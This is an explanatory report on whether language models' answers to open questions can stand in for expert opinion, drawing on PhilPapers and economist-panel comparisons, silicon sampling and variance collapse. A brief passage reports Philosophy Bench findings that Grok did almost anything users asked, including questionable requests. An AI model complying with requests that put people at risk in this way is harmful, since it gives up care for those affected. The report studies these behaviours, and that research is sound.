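# Predicting what AI models will say about open questions, and whether their answers can stand in for expert opinion

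## What is being predicted, and what a proxy for expert opinion would have to do

Language models are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. People ask them almost anything, including open questions, on which informed experts disagree and which no accepted result or method has yet settled. Researchers have tried to predict what models will say about such questions, and some have used models' answers as a proxy for expert opinion, in place of asking experts. How good a proxy these answers are depends on what they should match, and there is more than one candidate.

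The expert distribution on a question is the share of experts who favor each answer. For example, *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a late-2020 survey that asked philosophers up to 100 questions, including whether eating animals and animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances. Of those who answered, 48.0% accepted or leaned towards omnivorism (eating both is permissible), 26.5% vegetarianism (animal products but not animals), 18.4% veganism (neither), and 9.9% something else. The figures add up to a little over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. These shares are estimates, because only 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey.

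If a model answers "omnivorism" on behalf of these philosophers, it matches the largest group but misdescribes about half of the profession. It would be accurate to say that philosophers are split, but that wouldn't help someone decide what to eat.

### Three kinds of open question

Future evidence will settle some open questions. Nobody knows today whether a given detector will find a dark matter particle by 2035, but anyone will be able to look up the answer in 2036. Other questions have an answer that nobody may ever be able to check. Either one poet composed the *Iliad* or several did, but the evidence that would show which is probably lost.

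The question about eating animals belongs to neither group, because philosophers also dispute what would count as an answer. In the same survey, 62.1% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and 26.1% favoured anti-realism. They also disagreed about method: 49.5% counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful methods and 29.0% rejected it, while for experimental philosophy the figures were 32.6% and 35.9%. As long as these disagreements persist, it is hard to see what observation could settle the question.

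Many real questions combine a part that evidence will settle with a part that depends on values. Whether a rise in the minimum wage "works" depends partly on employment figures and partly on what one wants a minimum wage to do. The parts are still worth separating, because a proxy's answer can be marked right or wrong only on the part that evidence will settle. On the rest, we can check only whether the proxy agrees with the experts.

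### A verdict, an estimate or a panel

A researcher can ask a model for three things. The simplest is its own verdict on a question, such as whether eating animals is permissible. This report calls the reply the model's stated view, without claiming that the model believes it. A stated view is a default answer if the prompt assigns the model no role or perspective. The researcher can also ask for an estimate of the expert distribution, such as the percentage of professional philosophers who hold each position. Or the researcher can describe a philosopher to the model by specialism, country and career stage, have it answer as that person, repeat this for several hundred descriptions, and count the answers. This is a simulated panel, and researchers also call the method silicon sampling.

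Models give different answers about eating animals. In an informal test from January 2025, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, GPT-4o chose veganism, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose vegetarianism, and Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 chose omnivorism. The philosopher David Freeborn also ran the survey on a range of models, and most favoured veganism or vegetarianism, according to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*. He too is wary of calling such answers beliefs.

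GPT-4o's verdict was the least popular of the three named positions among philosophers. GPT-4o was not asked about philosophers' views, so its verdict was not a wrong prediction of them. Suppose the same model, when asked to estimate those views, gives 50% omnivorism, 25% vegetarianism, 15% veganism and 10% other, while a hundred simulated philosophers run on it all choose omnivorism. Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of shares are. It is half the sum of the absolute gaps between them, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. With the survey's shares rescaled to total 100%, the hypothetical estimate is 0.04 from the philosophers' shares and the hypothetical panel is 0.53 from them.

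Those two replies are invented, but real models can show the same kind of gap. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares estimates and panels on 100 questions from surveys of the US public. For the panel, GPT-4o answered every question as 100 different people with realistic mixes of race, sex, age, education, income and party. For the estimate, it stated in a single reply what share of people would choose each answer. The panel's average distance from the real survey was 0.46, and the estimate's was 0.22. Matching the simulated people to actual respondents did not help (0.48). The estimate was closer even on the 25 questions where it did worst (0.34, against 0.49 for the panel), so its advantage is not limited to cases where the model knows the population well. These results cover the American public and a model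 that has since been replaced, so they do not establish the size of the gap for experts, but they are enough to rule out treating an estimate and a panel as interchangeable.

People also distinguish their own views from their estimates of what others in their field think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, for their own views and for their guesses about their colleagues' views. The survey's designers suspected that researchers had a distorted picture of what their colleagues thought, perhaps because of social media or a few dominant voices.

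### How a model produces an answer

Four things shape the reply: the text the model learned from, the training that came afterwards, the prompt, and chance.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the words before it. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". To write a whole answer, the system picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. A model learns about meat from philosophy journals, but presumably also from recipe sites, campaign leaflets and forum arguments, and there is no reason to expect a view's weight in that mixture to equal its share among philosophers.

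A model that has had only this training is a base model. Companies then post-train it by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, and often by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards responses that a second model, fitted to human preferences, scores highly. Post-training can change which view the model states, and can make it state one view nearly every time. Jang and colleagues asked three small base models and their post-trained versions to produce answers in set proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. The average distance from the target was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the post-trained ones.

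Describing a persona in the prompt changes the probabilities of a model's answers, which is how a simulated panel works, but so do details that should not matter. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, the panel's distance from the public fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Some of what had looked like a simulated person's opinion was therefore an effect of how the prompt was worded and arranged.

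The last factor is random sampling. The system draws each token according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. If the model's raw scores for two options differ by *g*, the ratio of their probabilities is e^(*g*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. With *g* = 14 and *T* = 1, the higher-scoring option is about 1.2 million times as likely as the other. Jang and colleagues measured gaps that large in GPT-4o on some tasks; a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the maximum available was 2. Repeating a question a hundred times may therefore yield a hundred copies of one answer, which is easily mistaken for conviction or consensus. When they re-ran combinations of person and question from their panel 50 times each, 57% gave the same reply every time.

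### Where simulated panels came from

The method was first applied to American voters, using GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. In a 2023 journal article, Argyle and colleagues were concerned that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any population. They therefore took the mix of backgrounds from a real survey and used the model only to predict how people with each background would vote. The estimated share voting for a candidate is the sum, over all backgrounds, of P(vote | background) × P(background), where P(background) comes from the survey.

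"Out of One, Many" used GPT-3 to predict how respondents to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies voted. Each prompt was a short first-person backstory based on one respondent's own answers about traits such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and churchgoing, followed by "In 2016, I voted for" (or the relevant year). The predictions came from the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the candidates' names.

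| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 |
| 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 |
| 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 |

The simulated vote matched the person's real vote in 85% to 89% of cases. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans in every election, but 59%, 62% and 53% among independents, the last barely better than chance. The backstory already included party and ideology, which probably explain much of the agreement. A philosopher's specialism and career stage are unlikely to predict their view on eating animals as well as party membership predicts a vote.

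Researchers have since extended the method to experts, with some success on averages. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated and real physicists and philosophers of science on 30 statements, and the mean agreement scores differed by 8.4% for physicists and 8.9% for philosophers of science. But similar averages can hide different distributions of opinion, since a panel in which everyone is lukewarm can have the same mean as one split between enthusiasts and opponents. Newer models also still have difficulty matching general populations. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested panels built in two ways with GPT-5.4 and found that both diverged meaningfully from human samples. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed results.

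### Four tests of a proxy

A proxy can do well by one standard and badly by another. In rising order of difficulty, one could require that it

1. names the most common expert view;
2. reproduces the shares;
3. reproduces which views go together;
4. tracks the truth, where the truth later emerges.

Naming the most common view is easy when there is near-consensus, as with the 79.5% of philosophers who are realists about the external world. It means less when the field is almost evenly divided, as on abstract objects such as numbers, where 41.9% favour nominalism and 38.4% favour platonism. The most common view can also depend on who counts as an expert and how the options are grouped. Omnivorism is the most common answer on eating animals, but Bourget and Chalmers note that 44.9% of respondents favour either vegetarianism or veganism, as do 48.74% of specialists in normative ethics. If those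 two options are pooled, a proxy for ethicists might have to give the opposite answer from a proxy for philosophers in general.

Reproducing the shares is a stricter requirement, and the counting rule has to be fixed in advance. If philosophers who endorse several moral theories count towards each, deontology (the ethics of duties) leads consequentialism (the ethics of outcomes) by 32.1% to 30.6%. If only those who endorse a single theory count, consequentialism leads by 21.4% to 19.7%. Because the choice of rule makes that much difference, a two-point error in a proxy matters little.

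Even if a panel predicts exactly what share of experts hold each view, it may not predict which views they hold together. In the survey, 51.9% of philosophers favoured physicalism about the mind and 66.9% favoured atheism, which is compatible with anything from about 19% to 52% holding both views. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, put the correlation among real philosophers at about 0.52 between physicalism and atheism, and about 0.62 between physicalism and naturalism (roughly, the view that philosophy should be continuous with science). Argyle and colleagues call reproducing such correlations pattern correspondence. It matters to anyone who wants to know why experts disagree, or how a change of mind on one question might affect their views on another. A panel can also make the correlations too strong, as the simulated philosophers in Shi and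 Haupt's study did, and their answers varied too little.

Tracking the truth differs from the other three because it can be tested only on questions that evidence eventually settles, which excludes the ethics of eating animals. It can also conflict with them. If most experts turn out to be wrong, a proxy that faithfully matched their opinion was wrong too, and a model that disagreed with them would have been more accurate but a worse proxy. Anyone who uses a proxy therefore has to decide whether they want it to match expert opinion or the truth.

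### Why a share is not a probability

The share of experts who accept a claim can easily differ from the probability they assign to it, so "60% of experts accept X" does not imply "X is 60% likely". If every expert thinks X is 60% likely, all of them lean towards X and the share is 100%. If six in ten are certain of X and the rest are certain it is false, the share is 60%, although no expert would put the probability near that.

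Converting the share of experts who believe X into a probability that X is true requires assumptions about how reliable the experts are and how independently they reached their views. Suppose 60 of 100 experts say X is true and 40 say it is false, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If each expert is right 55% of the time, independently of the others, the surplus of 20 votes multiplies the odds by (0.55/0.45)^20, or about 55, which makes X about 98% likely. If each is right only half the time, the vote carries no information and X stays at 50%. If the field has a shared bias and each expert is right 45% of the time, X drops to about 2%.

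Independence matters as much as reliability. Experts who trained under the same few teachers provide less evidence than the same number of independent experts would, and simulated experts who all run on one model may provide very little more than a single answer would. In philosophy, even reliability is in doubt. Bourget and Chalmers consider whether philosophers' views might be a guide to philosophical truth, but they don't claim that they are because, they say, nobody knows whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

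## Comparisons with surveys of philosophers

Surveys have recorded philosophers' views, so philosophy is a convenient field for testing whether a model can match expert opinion, whether or not that opinion is a good guide to the truth. Two research teams have had models impersonate hundreds of individual experts and compared the replies with those experts' actual answers. Others have given models the survey without asking them to impersonate anyone.

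### Close averages, missing disagreement

Michele Pizzochero and Giorgia Dellaferrera built the panel in *Can Machines Philosophize?* from a 2024 survey by Henne and colleagues. In that survey, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements about scientific realism from 0 ("completely wrong") to 100 ("exactly right"). Scientific realism is roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including the parts nobody can see. The statements included "Electrons exist" and the claim that general relativity is only a tool for making predictions.

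The prompt for each physicist gave the person's field, their years of research, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. The prompt for each philosopher gave the person's position in the realism debate. This nearly gives the model the answer, so the physicists are the better test.

The main model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released before the survey came out, so it cannot have memorised the results. Its average rating was within 5 points of the physicists' on 10 of the 30 statements and within 10 points on 21. The largest gap, 24.6 points, was on the statement about general relativity as a mere tool. The mean gap was 8.4 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 8.6 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano. On a different questionnaire about realism, the mean gap was 7.2 points. The panel's answers also correctly showed physicists as more realist than philosophers of science,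 but the difference was 2.3 points instead of 4.3.

But two groups can have similar averages even when one disagrees much more than the other. If half of a group of physicists rate a statement 90 and the other half rate it 30, their average is 60 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 30. A panel whose members all answer between 55 and 65 has about the same average but very little spread.

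The standard deviation of the humans' ratings was higher than the panel's by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 points for philosophers of science. On most statements, the humans' ratings were either spread fairly evenly across the whole scale or clustered at one end, while the panel's ratings formed a bell shape.

The habit of giving moderate ratings may also explain two other results. The panel was 7.7 points less realist than the physicists and 5.6 points less realist than the philosophers. The humans leaned towards realism, so ratings closer to the middle would make the panel less realist by comparison. The panel was also more coherent, by 7.7 points compared with the physicists and 5.0 compared with the philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest, admittedly to provoke, that this might make machines the better philosophers. But their coherence score is 50 minus the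 average standard deviation of a respondent's own ratings, so someone who rated every statement 50 would get the maximum.

### The same loss across the whole of philosophy

Shi and Haupt ran a broader test with mostly newer models. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers, who had given a total of 5,281 answers to the 100 questions of the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Each prompt described one philosopher's university, country, doctorate, specialisms and interests, but not their views. The model chose from the survey's options. Shi and Haupt converted every answer to a number (reject 0, lean against 0.25, agnostic 0.5, lean towards 0.75, accept 1) and calculated the variance of the answers to each question.

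They tested six models released between 2023 and 2025, plus a version of one of them that they had trained on survey answers.

| Respondents | Variance per question | Strongest link between a profile trait and a view | Match with the humans' pattern of linked views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 0.156 |
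| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on survey answers | 0.028 | 0.71 | 0.083 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 0.041 |

The human philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as each panel's. On 10 questions, including why the universe's physical constants permit life, Claude assigned the same answer to all 277 philosophers. The philosophers' own answers were nearly unanimous on whether other minds exist (variance 0.002) and varied most on arguments for theism (0.17).

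The size of the gap depends on which option is used to measure variance when a question has more than two. The manuscript uses the option on which answers varied most. Shi and Haupt's project page uses the option with the most responses, which gives a human variance of 0.071, or 1.8 to 3.6 times the models' variances of 0.020 to 0.040. The human variance is larger under both methods.

Simulated members of the public vary even less in their answers than simulated philosophers do. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, both kinds of panel had only about a quarter of the standard deviation found in the World Values Survey. On each of eight questions, seven about ethical norms and one about immigration, every simulated person gave the same answer. By comparison, the variances in the table imply that GPT-5.1's simulated philosophers had about 65% of the human standard deviation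 and Claude's had about 83%.

The panels were least accurate on religion and politics. On the 0–1 scale, the root-mean-square error averaged 0.485 for immortality and 0.444 for politics, compared with 0.114 for other minds. Always answering "agnostic" would give an error of at most 0.5, so the models' profile-based guesses about immortality were of little use. Accuracy also differed greatly between models. Across the philosophy of religion, Claude's error was 0.19 and Llama's was 0.69, so Llama would have done better by always answering "agnostic".

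### What temperature 0 does to a panel

Shi and Haupt set the temperature to 0, so each model always gave its most likely answer. Two philosophers with identical profiles would get identical answers, and only differences between profiles could produce any variety. This matters more than it may seem. If *Y* is an answer and *P* a profile, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *P*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *P*)]

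The first part is the difference between the average views of people with different profiles. The second is the disagreement among people with the same profile. For a panel at temperature 0, the second is zero by construction.

Profile traits probably explain only a small part of the variation in real philosophers' views. In the full 2020 survey, the strongest correlation that Shi and Haupt report between a profile trait and a view is 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variance (0.29 squared). Several traits together would account for more, but most of a philosopher's opinions are still hard to predict from a CV.

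Suppose that every philosopher, whatever their profile, has a 60% chance of accepting some claim and a 40% chance of rejecting it. At temperature 0, a model with exactly these probabilities would answer "accept" for all 277 philosophers. It would be expected to get 60% of them right, and no other strategy would be expected to do better. But its answers would have zero variance, while the true variance is 0.24. A simulated panel can therefore fail to show disagreement among philosophers even when the model's probabilities reflect it.

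The experiment therefore shows that panels run this way understate disagreement, but not that the models lack information about it. Shi and Haupt leave the effect of temperature to future work. Raising the temperature would probably recover only part of the missing disagreement, given how often GPT-4o repeated itself in Jang and colleagues' panel of the American public.

### Missing answers and a lopsided sample

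The philosophers' answers are also incomplete. The survey data covers 277 philosophers and 100 questions, but 80.9% of the 27,700 possible answers are missing, which leaves about 53 per question. Shi and Haupt argue that philosophers skip questions outside their expertise, regardless of which side they would take. But philosophers who are undecided presumably skip questions too, and they would have given middling answers. Leaving them out would make the profession look more divided than it is.

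Between 30% and 64% of each model's answers are also missing. Shi and Haupt attribute this to unreadable replies and refusals in one place, but to unreadable replies alone in another. Yet they could read every reply from the three commercial models, including Claude, which has the largest share of missing answers. A cleaner test would score each model only on the questions that a given philosopher answered.

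These gaps probably don't account for the whole effect. The much larger full survey found deep divisions on many of the same questions, so the disagreement that the panels lack is real. The sample's other obvious flaw is that 73.8% of it was North American, compared with 50.4% of the full survey. That probably made the effect Shi and Haupt found look smaller, since a geographically narrower group should disagree less. Their finding that the panels vary too little survives these objections, but the size of the shortfall remains uncertain.

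### Do models stereotype specialists?

Shi and Haupt also argue that models treat a person's specialty as strong evidence of their views. GPT-5.1 nearly always paired a specialty in philosophy of biology with the biological view of personal identity, which holds that a person is fundamentally a living organism. The correlation was 0.93, whereas the full human survey showed no significant link between the two.

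Some of the links that models draw between philosophers' specialties and their views are correct. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 77.8% accept or lean towards theism, 60.8 percentage points more than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this association. Models exaggerated other real links. Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 points more likely than other philosophers to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but the difference in the models' answers averaged 68.9 points.

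Temperature 0 could cause this kind of exaggeration by itself, because the model always picks the likelier answer. If 55% of specialists and 45% of everyone else accept a claim, the model will predict that all the specialists accept it and all the others reject it, even if its probabilities for both groups are accurate. This turns a 10-point difference into a 100-point one.

The biology case is harder to explain away. If specialists and non-specialists are equally likely to hold a view, the best guess should be the same for both. Four of the seven models made philosophers of biology more likely than other philosophers to hold the biological view, by 43 points on average. The similarity between the two names may have caused this. However, Shi and Haupt's sample included fewer than five of the relevant specialists and showed a difference of 11.4 points, so it can't rule out a modest real effect.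 The evidence that the stereotype is false comes mainly from the full survey.

The models did not exaggerate every link between a profile trait and a view. The average correlation was 0.099 for the humans and between 0.077 and 0.091 for the models. This is weak evidence that only a few extreme cases are wrong, because the human figure may be mostly noise. With around 53 answers per question, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 0.1, so the human figure is a poor guide to how strong the links should be.

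Shi and Haupt have become more cautious about what the stereotypes explain. In their manuscript, they describe the loss of variety as "driven in part by" stereotypes, but in the abstract of the April 2026 version they write "associated in part with". The weaker wording is safer because stereotyping adds differences between specialists and other philosophers, so on its own it could increase a panel's total variance.

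### Which views go together

Shi and Haupt tested whether the panels' answers occurred in realistic combinations. They calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, for the humans and for each model, and measured how well each model's correlations matched the humans'. A perfect match would score 1. Claude scored highest, at 0.156, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly below the older GPT-4o (see the last column of the table).

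Shi and Haupt also used principal component analysis to find a few underlying dimensions along which respondents differ. The six largest dimensions accounted for 22.4% of the variance among humans and 28% to 34% in the models' panels, so in this sense the panels' disagreement was simpler. GPT-4o's largest dimension was mostly about mind and consciousness, whereas they describe the humans' largest dimension as spanning logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind.

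These results are less reliable than the finding that variety is lost. If answering one question made a philosopher no more likely to answer another, only about 10 of the 277 would have answered both questions in a typical pair. Some philosophers answer many questions, which raises that number, but its average across pairs can't exceed 53. The random error in a correlation near zero is about 0.33 with 10 people and 0.14 with 53. Much of the pattern in the philosophers' correlations may therefore be noise, and even a perfect panel would score well below 1. Comparing one half of the philosophers with the other would show what score is realistic.

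The main text and the appendix also describe the humans' largest dimension differently. In the main text, the five questions that contribute most include mind uploading and other minds. The appendix lists other questions instead, including some about logic and metaontology. It would be unwise to conclude much from the contrast with GPT-4o. A mismatch in structure is likely, given how strongly views are tied to specialisms in some panels, but its size can't be determined from these data.

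### Training a model on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B by training it on responses to the 2009 PhilPapers survey. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that gives a model pairs of answers and makes one more probable relative to the other. The preferred answer was the philosopher's actual response, and the other was its opposite, such as "reject" for someone who had accepted. The training set contained 3,434 examples from 226 philosophers.

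Training brought the overall distribution of correlations between views closer to that of humans, reducing the divergence between the two by 60%, from 0.155 to 0.062. But the match for particular pairs of questions barely changed, going from 0.064 to 0.083. The model's errors shrank in the areas where they had been largest, from 0.69 to 0.32 in the philosophy of religion and from 0.54 to 0.25 in applied ethics.

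The trained model's answers were less varied, with the variance per question falling from 0.042 to 0.028. On 15 questions, it assigned every philosopher the same answer. It also replied "combination of views" 2,312 times where the survey offered no such option, up from 686.

Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have overfitted, that the training set may have been too small, or that DPO pushes a model towards a single "correct" position. Another possibility is that, because the 2009 answers came without demographic details, the model could learn which views were popular but had little chance to learn who dissents from them. A training set that linked views to full profiles would help to separate these explanations. The experiment shows that one method, used with one small model, corrected some averages but made the answers less varied.

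### Models answering for themselves

David Freeborn gave models the 2020 survey and found that they "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree", according to excerpts from his blog that Northeastern University published. This surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having different outlooks. The excerpts include no figures or list of models, so it is hard to say how strong the agreement was.

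Some agreement among models would be expected even if they had perfect information about philosophers' views. If philosophers split 52 to 48 on a question and ten models each give the more popular answer, the models will be unanimous.

That doesn't explain why models sometimes side with a less popular view, such as preferring vegetarianism or veganism to omnivorism. The models in Freeborn's study also differed from philosophers in treating reasons, rather than value, as more basic in ethics. He thinks their answers resemble those of "Bayesian rationalists", who try to reason with explicit probabilities, and of effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good. He suggests training data and system prompts (standing instructions that a company gives its model) as possible causes.

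The resemblance to effective altruists has a little informal support. *The AIs seem like EAs* describes a test that used two prompts. In the discussion of it, one participant reports that models often mention effective altruism or the charity evaluator GiveWell by name, even when the question is slanted toward a different view.

An earlier informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, shows the same mixture of agreement and unpopular choices. In January 2025 its author asked five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, how they would answer the survey if they had opinions. All five chose physicalism about the mind and moral realism, each favoured by only a modest majority of philosophers. Four of the five chose platonism about abstract objects, although slightly more philosophers favour nominalism.

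The answers were not always consistent. GPT-4o said it would push a man off a footbridge to save others because this minimised harm, which is a consequentialist reason, but it named virtue ethics as its moral theory. Each model answered each question only once, in one wording, so we can't tell whether an answer reflects a stable view or chance. Newer models have since replaced all five.

Evidence on more recent models is limited and mixed. A reader's comment on *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026) describes a debate in which GPT-5 defended moral realism and Claude Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism, until Opus conceded. This single anecdote suggests that the unanimity of January 2025 did not last, and that argument can change a model's stated view.

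A more systematic test found clear differences between companies' models. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, in which Benedict Brady tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 100 ethical dilemmas, such as one where a doctor tries to get a minor into a cancer study by bypassing the protocol. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked.

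This is compatible with Freeborn's result. A questionnaire is about which theory is right, while Philosophy Bench covers what to do when a user wants something questionable, and companies may train their models very differently for such requests. The Philosophy Bench scores also depend on the judgement of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which decided by majority vote whether each response put outcomes or duties first. Agreement on survey questions is therefore weak evidence that models would give the same advice.

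### How well philosophers know their own profession

Philosophers are also unreliable at predicting their colleagues' opinions. In November 2009, Bourget and Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers survey, which collected answers to 30 questions from 931 philosophers in 99 departments. They also asked philosophers to guess the results, and *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, their 2014 paper, reports that the guesses were quite inaccurate. A model that overestimated support for physicalism by ten percentage points might still predict philosophers' views more accurately than many philosophers do.

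The tests above don't show how models compare with philosophers at estimating what philosophers believe, because none of them involved asking for an estimate. A direct test would be to ask both a model and a group of philosophers what percentage of philosophers hold each view, then compare their average errors. Models may well be more accurate when estimating these percentages than when simulating a panel of respondents, as GPT-4o was with the American public.

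The results of both PhilPapers surveys are online, however, so a recent model might have memorized them. A fair test would need a survey whose results came out after the model's training, or questions that nobody has yet surveyed philosophers about. Panels also need a human baseline. For Shi and Haupt's experiment, that would be a philosopher who reads 277 colleagues' CVs and guesses their answers. That philosopher would probably make many mistakes too, since it is hard to infer most views from a CV.

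## Comparisons with panels of economists and other specialists

Economists answer surveys more often than philosophers do, so researchers can run larger tests of whether models can stand in for experts. Some of the economists' answers are forecasts, so researchers can compare the models' answers with what actually happened as well as with what the economists said.

The Clark Center's panels, formerly the IGM Economic Experts Panel, ask prominent academic economists whether they agree with propositions on subjects such as trade, monetary policy and financial regulation. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 responses from 179 economists to 885 propositions between November 2011 and January 2026. They put the same propositions to 15 models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

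Gürdal and Torul told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose between "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", give a reason in one or two sentences, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Each model answered each proposition once, at a temperature of 0, so the study tested whether a model's single answer matched the experts' most common one and did not simulate a panel. The results may understate what the models can do, because the study used only one wording of the prompt and only two DeepSeek models used extended reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering).

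### Matching the most common answer

Gemini 3.0 Flash gave the economists' most common answer most often, on 64.6% of propositions, followed by GPT-5.2 at 63.6%. The average across the 15 models was 57.8%. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4o, from 2024, came third at 61.4%, while Grok 4.1 came last at 45.2%, below its predecessor Grok 4 (59.0%).

Individual economists gave the most common answer only 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. This does not show that those models have greater expertise, since a panel exists partly to record dissent. A more useful comparison would be with a respondent who always answered "agree". Excluding abstentions, 41% of the economists' votes were "agree", so it was probably the most common answer on a large share of propositions.

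If answers one step away from the most common one also count as matches, the match rates rise to between 78% and 97%. This standard is lenient, because someone who always answered "uncertain" would meet it on every proposition except those where the most common answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

The models also used the scale differently from the economists.

| Answer | Economists' votes | Models' votes | Positions inferred from models' reasons |
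|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% | 22.3% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% | 24.2% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% | 18.7% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% | 13.9% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | 0% | 0% |

The models almost never chose "strongly agree". Part of the gap with the economists is expected, because a single verdict leaves out minority views, including those of economists who strongly agree. But that can hardly explain why four of the five companies' flagship models never chose "strongly agree" in 885 attempts.

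Every model did 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points worse on propositions about what should happen than on those about what is the case. Gürdal and Torul separated the two kinds by keyword, so the split is rough, but the result fits the idea that a proxy is less reliable when the answer depends on values.

Two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. The models matched one another more often than they matched the most popular view, so their agreement must come partly from departing from that view in the same way. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company (69.2% and 70.8%), so polling several companies' models adds little variety.

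### Recent questions and divided experts

The models' match rates fell for propositions published after 2019. One possible reason is that their training data contained less about recent questions. Another is that recent questions divided the economists more.

To separate the two, Gürdal and Torul measured how far the models' answers were, on average, from the economists' most common answer on each of 872 propositions. They then used regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with others, to relate this error to the year. The error grew by 0.007 points a year on the five-point scale, and allowing for question length barely changed that. But when they allowed for the spread of the economists' votes and the share who voted "uncertain", the effect of the year shrank by about 74%, to 0.002, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Both measures of disagreement strongly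 predicted error.

Recent propositions were therefore harder mainly because economists were more divided over them. The original trend was weak, though. It was 0.007 points a year, or about 0.1 points over 14 years, and the year alone explained 0.4% of the variation in error. Adding the measures of disagreement raised this to 8.8%.

Gürdal and Torul conclude that models depend on training data that contains a clear consensus. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the training data contained about each proposition. A simpler reason to expect more errors where experts disagree is that the most common answer there is partly a matter of chance. Each proposition received about 43 votes on average. If 40% of the profession agreed with a proposition and 35% were uncertain, a sample of 43 would put "uncertain" ahead about a third of the time, so nobody could reliably predict the most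 common answer. Economists also matched one another less often on the most divisive third of propositions (31.2%) than on the least divisive third (46.5%).

### Before and after the training cutoff

As with the PhilPapers surveys, models may have seen the panels' results in training. If a model relies on memory, its errors should jump for propositions published just after its training data ends. Gürdal and Torul looked for such a jump in Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, two older models with enough propositions published after their cutoffs to test. They used regression discontinuity to compare errors just before and just after each model's cutoff, with propositions from a year and a half on either side.

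Gemini's error rose by 0.213 points (p = 0.028, meaning chance alone would produce a change this large less than 3% of the time). Haiku's fell by 0.053 (p = 0.664), which chance could easily explain. Gürdal and Torul suggest that some model families can handle new questions while others rely on memorised precedents.

Two models are weak evidence for a difference between families. Given its p-value, Haiku's true change could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.29 to +0.19, so it could have jumped nearly as much as Gemini. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is not significant at the 5% level. The later propositions may also have been more divisive. The result gives some reason to suspect that memory raises match rates, but it doesn't show by how much.

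### Inferring positions from reasons

Because the models so rarely chose "strongly agree", Gürdal and Torul also tried to infer each model's position from the reason it gave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five reference justifications for each proposition, one for each possible answer. An OpenAI model then converted these texts and the models' reasons into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. The probability of answer *k* is

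π(*k*) = exp(cos(*e*, *r*(*k*)) / 0.01) / Σ exp(cos(*e*, *r*(*j*)) / 0.01),

where *e* is the embedding of the model's reason, *r*(*k*) is the embedding of the reference justification for answer *k*, cos measures how similar they are, and the sum runs over all five answers.

The models' reasons had an average probability of 22.3% for "strongly agree" and 13.9% for "strongly disagree" (last column of the table above), both much higher than for their votes. Gürdal and Torul think the reasons express strong positions that don't show up in the votes, most plausibly because RLHF makes models choose neutral options.

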